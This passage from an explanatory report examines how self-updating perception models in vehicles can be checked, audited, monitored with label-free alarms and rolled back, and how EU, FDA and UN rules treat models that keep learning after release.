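Each of these measures slows adaptation somewhat to gain stability. A car that enters fog needs its model to change within minutes, but if the car runs for months, any one batch should hardly change the model. The learning rate, the teacher's averaging rate and the strength of an anchor set this balance, and their best values depend on how quickly conditions change and how long the system will run.

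Sójka and colleagues showed that accuracy over long runs can depend heavily on the learning rate. Multiplying it by ten raised AdaContrast's accuracy on 20 rounds of CIFAR10-C from 81.8% to 83.6%, but cut CoTTA's from 56.0% to 10.3%, about the level of random guessing. Studies also disagree about how Tent performs on CIFAR10-C. The survey reports an error above 50% after ten rounds, while Press and colleagues saw no collapse after 100 million images. Different settings are the most likely explanation.

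Engineers can't safely choose these values by watching the label-free loss, which may keep improving during a collapse. Tuning on a short labelled test can also mislead them. Press and colleagues found that EATA scored 47.1% on a held-out test with a penalty strength of 100, the best setting, and 44.0% with the default of 2,000. On hard CCC, the default did better, scoring 8.7% against 3.8% for the weaker penalty. A setting that passes a one-hour trial therefore needs further checks on labelled data as the model keeps changing.

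Ordinary driving is also not the only source of harmful updates, since anyone who controls what the system sees can steer what it learns.

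## Checking an updated model before and after release

An update can go wrong through drift or because someone put a misleading poster beside the road. In either case, the model in use is no longer the one engineers tested, and a test result applies to only one set of weights. CoTTA changes its weights after every batch, so at ten updates a second, the tested model is 36,000 updates out of date after an hour.

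A model's confidence can't show that the model has got worse, because confidence can keep rising while accuracy collapses. A useful check needs evidence unaffected by the updates, such as labels from people, the output of an older model, or a later view of the same object.

### A fixed labelled test

The simplest check before release is to test the updated model on labelled recordings that are never used in training. Engineers release the model only if it reaches a minimum score.

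An updated model can have a better overall score but do worse on an important class. Suppose the test contains 950 cars and 50 cyclists. The old model finds 855 cars and 40 cyclists, and the updated one finds 884 cars and 30 cyclists. Total recall rises from 89.5% to 91.4%, but recall for cyclists drops from 80% to 60%. A release gate therefore needs a separate minimum score for each important class and condition, with enough examples of each to measure it reliably.

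A fixed test is best for detecting forgetting. Recordings from clear days show whether updates made over the winter have harmed detection in summer, but not whether the labels the model produced in fog were right. Checking those labels requires people to label some foggy recordings by hand.

The test also becomes less reliable the more it is reused to choose between models. If 20 candidate models are all 95% accurate and make independent errors, the best of them will score about 96.9% on average in a test of 475 objects. An engineer who always picks the top scorer is partly selecting for luck. Similarly, manufacturers can overfit their vehicles to known test scenarios, according to *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank. The forum recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising the scenarios.

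### How many labels an audit needs

After release, people can label a small random sample of what the model has just processed. Suppose the model was 95% accurate when engineers tested it, and they want to notice if it falls to 92%. The number of labels they need is roughly

$$n=\left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is 0.95 and *p*<sub>1</sub> is 0.92. The value *z*<sub>α</sub> depends on how often the engineers will tolerate a false alarm, and *z*<sub>β</sub> depends on how reliably they want to catch a real drop in accuracy. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the drop, *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.645, *z*<sub>β</sub> is 0.842, and *n* is 383. The engineers would raise the alarm at 27 or more errors. They should expect about 19 errors from a model that is still 95% accurate and about 31 from one that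 has dropped to 92%.

| Audit | False alarms | Falls caught | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known starting accuracy of 95% | 5% | 80% | 383 |
| The same, catching more falls | 5% | 90% | 555 |
| The same, with fewer false alarms | 1% | 90% | 812 |
| Starting accuracy measured by an equal audit | 5% | 80% | 1,668 in total |

Smaller changes cost far more to detect. Noticing a fall from 95% to 94% takes 3,118 labels at the settings in the first row.

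At 70 seconds per 3D box, 383 labels take about seven and a half hours. The count of 383 assumes that the objects are independent, but objects from the same drive are not. If auditors label ten objects per drive and the errors within a drive have a correlation of 0.2, ten labels carry as much information as 3.6 independent ones, and the audit needs about 1,070 labels. For a rare class, the sample must be larger still. If cyclists make up 2% of objects, a random sample needs about 19,000 objects to include 383 cyclists. Auditors can't avoid this by checking only the boxes the detector labelled "cyclist", because that would leave out every cyclist it missed.

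Repeating the audit also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each weekly audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a healthy model has a 64% chance of triggering at least one in 20 weeks.

### Running the new model silently

Engineers can also test the updated model on current roads by running it alongside the old one during normal driving, with only the old model's output reaching the controls. This practice is often called shadow mode.

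Comparing the old and new models on the same objects also greatly reduces the labeling an audit requires, because people only need to label the objects on which the models disagree. Suppose only the old model is right on 5% of objects, and only the new one is right on 2%. The new model is then three percentage points less accurate. To detect that drop as reliably as the 383-label audit, both models must process about 480 objects, but they disagree on only about 34. People label those 34 and count how often each model was right.

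The 34 labels show which model is better but not how good either one is, because nobody checks the frames where the models agree. If both miss a pedestrian in fog, the comparison won't catch the mistake. Hindsight labels can expose some of these shared mistakes.

Running an updated model silently works well for overnight retraining, because the finished model can wait to be checked. It conflicts with updating a model during use. If a car's model adapts to fog but has to run silently until someone has checked it, the car will have left the fog before the update can help.

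### Rollback

When a check fails, the operator needs an earlier version to return to. Unlike the resets described earlier, rollback restores the last version that passed a test, which may suit local conditions much better than the source model. The operator should still keep the source model, because a slow decline can go undetected through several release checks in a row.

Bad labels remain after engineers restore the earlier weights. If the faulty model labelled last week's recordings, the next round of training will bring back some of its mistakes. The system therefore has to record which model version produced each pseudo-label, so that engineers can delete the affected ones.

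Rolling back a model in the middle of a drive is riskier than between drives, because a model that has drifted in heavy fog may still detect more than the version it replaced. When an alarm goes off, it may be safer to slow or stop the vehicle and change the model later.

### A sequential alarm that needs no labels

People can't audit a model that changes ten times a second, so researchers have looked for alarms that work on unlabelled data. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents one for classifiers that update themselves. It builds on *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), which describes an alarm for a stream of labelled examples, such as the results of an ongoing audit.

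The labelled version compares two numbers. The first is *U*, a cautious upper estimate of the source model's error rate, based on labelled data from before release. The second is *L*<sub>t</sub>, a cautious lower estimate of the average error rate since release, up to time *t*. The alarm goes off when

$$L_t>U+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

where ε<sub>tol</sub> is the loss of accuracy the operator will accept, for example five percentage points. What makes the test suitable for continuous use is that *L*<sub>t</sub> comes from a confidence sequence. An ordinary confidence interval holds for one planned look at the data, but a confidence sequence holds at every moment simultaneously. The guarantee is

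$$P(\text{a false alarm at any time})\le\alpha_{\text{test}}+\alpha_{\text{source}}$$

The two α values are the chances that *L*<sub>t</sub> and *U* are wrong. The operator can check the model after every batch without increasing that risk, which solves the problem of the weekly audits. Schirmer and colleagues set the values to 0.175 and 0.025, accepting up to a 20% chance of a false alarm over the whole run.

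To do without labels, the method flags every prediction whose uncertainty, one minus the highest class probability, is above a threshold λ. The true error rate then equals

$$\text{flagged}-\text{flagged but right}+\text{not flagged but wrong}$$

Only the first of these is visible during use. The method therefore takes the share of "flagged but right" predictions from labelled calibration images and subtracts it from the share of flagged predictions in use. For plain right-or-wrong errors, the result is a valid lower limit on the error rate if

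$$\text{flagged but right, in use}\;\le\;\text{flagged but right, calibration}+\text{not flagged but wrong, in use}$$

This is the method's central assumption, and the invented figures below show how it can hold or fail. They omit statistical margins. The alarm limit is 15%, which is the calibration error of 10% plus a tolerance of five points.

| | Calibration | Fog | Hesitant at night | Confidently wrong |
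|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12% | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| Flagged but right | 4% | 9% | 20% | 1% |
| Not flagged but wrong | 2% | 6% | 2% | 40% |
| True error rate | 10% | 27% | 12% | 44% |
| Estimated lower limit | – | 26% | 26% | 1% |
| Alarm | – | Correct | False | Missed |

In fog, the assumption holds and the estimate is close to the truth. At night, the model assigns low confidence to many correct answers, so the assumption fails and the operator gets a false alarm. In the last column, the assumption holds and the lower limit is valid, but it is too low to be useful because the model assigns high confidence to its wrong answers. The guarantee limits false alarms but does not limit missed ones.

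Schirmer and colleagues reduce the danger of confident mistakes by choosing the threshold λ again after every model update. They run the updated model on 1,000 labelled source images and pick the threshold that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If Tent has made the model more certain of everything, the threshold moves too. The scores don't need to be calibrated, but wrong answers must still tend to be less certain than right ones. This step takes a lot of computation, since a car that updated its model ten times a second would have to process 10,000 calibration images a second. It could choose the threshold less often, but the threshold might then no longer fit the current model.

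In tests with four adaptation methods, the alarm stayed silent on ordinary photographs and on satellite images on which the model's error rate rose but remained within the tolerance. Under the strongest image noise, it went off in fewer than 25 steps for every method. A simpler alarm, which used the model's average uncertainty directly as an estimate of its error rate, missed the failure in all but one case in the test where noise grew gradually.

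The researchers then set Tent's learning rate far too high, which made it collapse and give every image the same class. The alarm soon detected the collapse, even though it depends on the collapsed model's own uncertainty. It worked less well for methods that adapt only a classifier's last layer, because those methods compress the differences in uncertainty. Measuring the distance from an image's features to the nearest class's reference point worked better for them.

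A car cannot yet rely on such an alarm. The guarantee requires independent data, but video frames are not independent of one another. Nobody can verify the central assumption after deployment without labels. A detector also outputs no uncertainty for a pedestrian it missed, so the method would need a substitute for missing predictions.

The alarm can also be slow, because it tracks the average error since monitoring began. If a model runs for ten hours at a 10% error rate and the rate then jumps to 40%, the average takes another two hours to pass 15%, even without any statistical margin. Restarting the average at each drive would shorten the delay, but every restart would add a risk of a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delay may be too long where late detection is much more harmful than a false alarm, as it is with pedestrians.

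### Betting against the model

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, take a different approach, in which the system places imaginary bets that conditions have changed. It first records the entropies of the source model's predictions on familiar images. For each new image, it calculates *u*, the share of those recorded entropies that are no higher than the new one. If nothing has changed, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The system then multiplies its imaginary money by

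$$b=1+\epsilon\,(u-0.5)$$

where ε is the size and direction of the bet. Under unchanged conditions, *u* averages 0.5 and *b* averages 1, so no betting strategy can be expected to make money. The chance of ever turning 1 unit into 100 is at most 1%. If fog raises entropy so that *u* is 0.9 for every image, a bet with ε = 1 multiplies the money by 1.4 each time, and it passes 100 after 14 images.

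The bets also control the updates. Tent always pushes entropy down, but this method is designed to restore the distribution of entropies the model had on familiar data. When there is no evidence of a shift, ε is zero and the target equals the current entropy, so there is no reason to change the model. This should prevent unnecessary updates to a model that already suits its surroundings.

When used as an alarm, however, the method detects a change in entropy rather than a loss of accuracy, as Schirmer and colleagues point out. Fog may raise entropy without causing many errors. More worryingly, an update can return entropy to normal without correcting the mistakes, and the alarm would then stop.

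Some warning signs come from how a car drives rather than from the model's scores. A European Commission paper of October 2026, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, tested measures of risky driving on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A fleet operator could check whether its cars get too close to the vehicle ahead more often after an update. But a car measures that distance with its own sensors, so a vehicle that its perception system misses may not be counted.

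### Face ID asks for a passcode

Apple's Face ID, which unlocks a phone by recognising its owner's face, is a widely used product that learns from its own matches. It turns an infrared image and a depth map of the face into a mathematical representation and compares this with the stored representation. Apple describes two ways the stored data changes.

After a successful match, Face ID may keep the new representation of the face if its quality is good enough. Its label is a pseudo-label, since the system's own decision is the only evidence that the face belongs to the owner. To limit the damage from a wrong label, Apple uses the new data for only a finite number of further matches and then discards it.

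Face ID can also learn from a failed match. If a face falls short of a match but scores above a second threshold, and the user enters the passcode immediately afterwards, Face ID captures the face again and adds it to the stored data. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* gives the example of someone who shaves off a full beard. A confidence threshold would normally discard such hard examples, but here the passcode provides a label, and its errors are unrelated to beards or lighting.

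The passcode proves only that the user knows the code, so a similar-looking brother who knows it could train the phone to accept his own face. But Face ID has safeguards that many self-training systems lack. Its updates expire, and the phone regularly requires proof of identity other than a face match, for example after five failed matches or, according to Apple's *FaceID Security Guide*, 48 hours without an unlock. Apple also describes updating only the stored face data, not the neural network that processes it, which is a much smaller change than retraining a detector.

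### Fleets learn centrally

Carmakers can collect recordings from many vehicles, retrain one model on their own servers, and send the tested result to every car. At an investor event in April 2019, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described such a cycle for predicting when another car will cut in. Tesla's cars sent back examples, later frames showed which of the other cars had changed lanes, and Tesla ran the retrained network in shadow mode to collect its mistakes before giving it any control. Tesla's patents on hindsight labelling describe a similar use of later frames.

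The supplier and carmaker associations CLEPA and OICA presented a comparable practice to a UN regulatory working group in *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023). The expert from the International Telecommunication Union praised the paper for highlighting a sequence of development, testing, freezing and deployment. "Freezing" means the model's weights no longer change once testing is complete.

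There is much less evidence of learning inside individual cars. A 2021 UN meeting record, also on GlobalAutoRegs, lists continuous learning in a single vehicle, rather than across a fleet, among the issues regulators still had to address. None of these records describes a production car that retrains its own detector. Cars do adjust some things themselves. For example, according to Tesla's owner's manuals, a new car's cameras calibrate themselves while it is driven, but this corrects for how the cameras are mounted and doesn't teach the network to recognise anything.

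### What the European Union's AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act permits some high-risk systems to keep learning after release. Under Article 15, as adopted in 2024, their providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops, of which self-training is one.

Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. To allow for learning, Article 43 exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first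 assessment. A provider could plausibly document which weights may change, what data may be used to update them, and how much accuracy may change. A description as general as "the model will adapt to local conditions" would be hard to defend as a predetermined change.

The preamble, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, adds that monitoring after release is key to addressing risks from systems that keep learning. Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents.

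None of these requirements applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products, as the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

Even then, Articles 15 and 43 will not apply directly to cars. Motor vehicles fall under Section B of the Act's Annex I, and Article 2 excludes the products in that section from most of the Act. Instead, the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes later vehicle rules. Those requirements include Article 15 but not Article 43, so the exemption for predetermined changes does not automatically extend to cars. Both articles could apply directly to a camera system used as a safety component in managing road traffic, a use listed in Annex III.

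### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in developing the idea of approving changes in advance. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), applies to medical devices that contain AI, such as software that finds tumours in scans. The manufacturer submits a plan for future changes with the device. Once the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

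A predetermined change control plan has three parts, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes the intended modifications, sets out how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their effects. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) stress that the plan covers only the specified changes, and that other significant modifications can still require a new submission.

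The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as those that people make, so it doesn't rule out a device that updates itself. However, it is difficult to write a validation method that works without a person. A hospital scanner that retrains every month can run each candidate model on a fixed labelled test and reject any that fails. A model that changes with every image would have to pass such a test thousands of times a day, or stay within limits that the manufacturer has already shown to be safe. The guidance's recommendations are not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan loses the benefit of that plan.

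### Rules for automated vehicles

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). There is a UN Regulation for countries where authorities approve vehicle types before sale, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation that also suits countries with other systems. The UN Regulation, which will be Regulation 185, is not yet in force. Under a notice dated 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 if no more than a fifth of them do.

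The UN rules on automated driving systems rely more on the manufacturer's evidence than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, as the meeting records in UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) show. A manufacturer must run a safety management system and present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that an authority or designated assessor reviews that case, that the vehicle must support software updates, and that the manufacturer must monitor its performance on the road. European Union rules for approving driverless systems already require manufacturers to report data from vehicles in use.

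UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that manufacturers validate AI systems before deployment and that updates not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. The carmakers' representative agreed to a similar principle in the discussion of *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper from FIA, the international motoring federation, accepting that a new version of AI software relevant to approval needs its own approval. UN Regulation 156 already requires manufacturers to determine whether each software update affects an approved function.

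A detector that retrains itself overnight produces a new version every morning. Current practice seems to require someone to assess a significantly changed version before it is used. But "significantly" is open to interpretation, and nobody has settled how many small updates add up to a significant change.

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that authorities assess how a manufacturer manages data, training, testing, changes and monitoring, so that they would not have to re-approve every model update. This resembles the FDA's plans but moves more of the assessment from the product to the company. It also requires expertise that authorities may not have. According to an earlier proposal for a UN working group, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI.

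The international standards body ISO has published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by errors or inadequate outputs of AI components in production cars, including the trained model, according to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*. Manufacturers can use it to support a safety case, but it is not a law. The United States has no equivalent of the new UN approval procedure. Its road safety agency is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may cover continuous monitoring and improvements after release.

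### Frozen models or learning ones

The main argument for freezing a model is that its test results still apply to the model in the car. If one car misses a cyclist, engineers can rerun the same weights on the recording, find the cause, and correct every other car that uses those weights. If 100,000 cars each trained their own detector, engineers would have 100,000 models to investigate, and auditing each one with 383 labels would take about 38 million labels.

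Defenders of learning models can argue that engineers could test the update procedure instead of every model it produces. Engineers would run updates on thousands of recorded drives and set limits based on the worst results. But ETA's late collapse shows how hard it is to make those tests long enough.

A model's accuracy can still change when its weights are frozen. If roads, vehicles or weather change, an old test result may no longer apply. In tests by Schirmer and colleagues, the unadapted network exceeded the error limit earlier than the one Tent was updating as image noise grew. The label-free alarm's central assumption also failed persistently only for the unadapted network, so a frozen model needs monitoring as much as a learning one.

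For lasting changes, such as a new city or sensor, a manufacturer can get most of the benefit of both approaches by training the model on recordings, testing it, and releasing it as a new frozen version. Only short-lived conditions, such as a bank of fog, require the model to learn on the road, and FogTTA's gain from doing so was small even in artificial fog.
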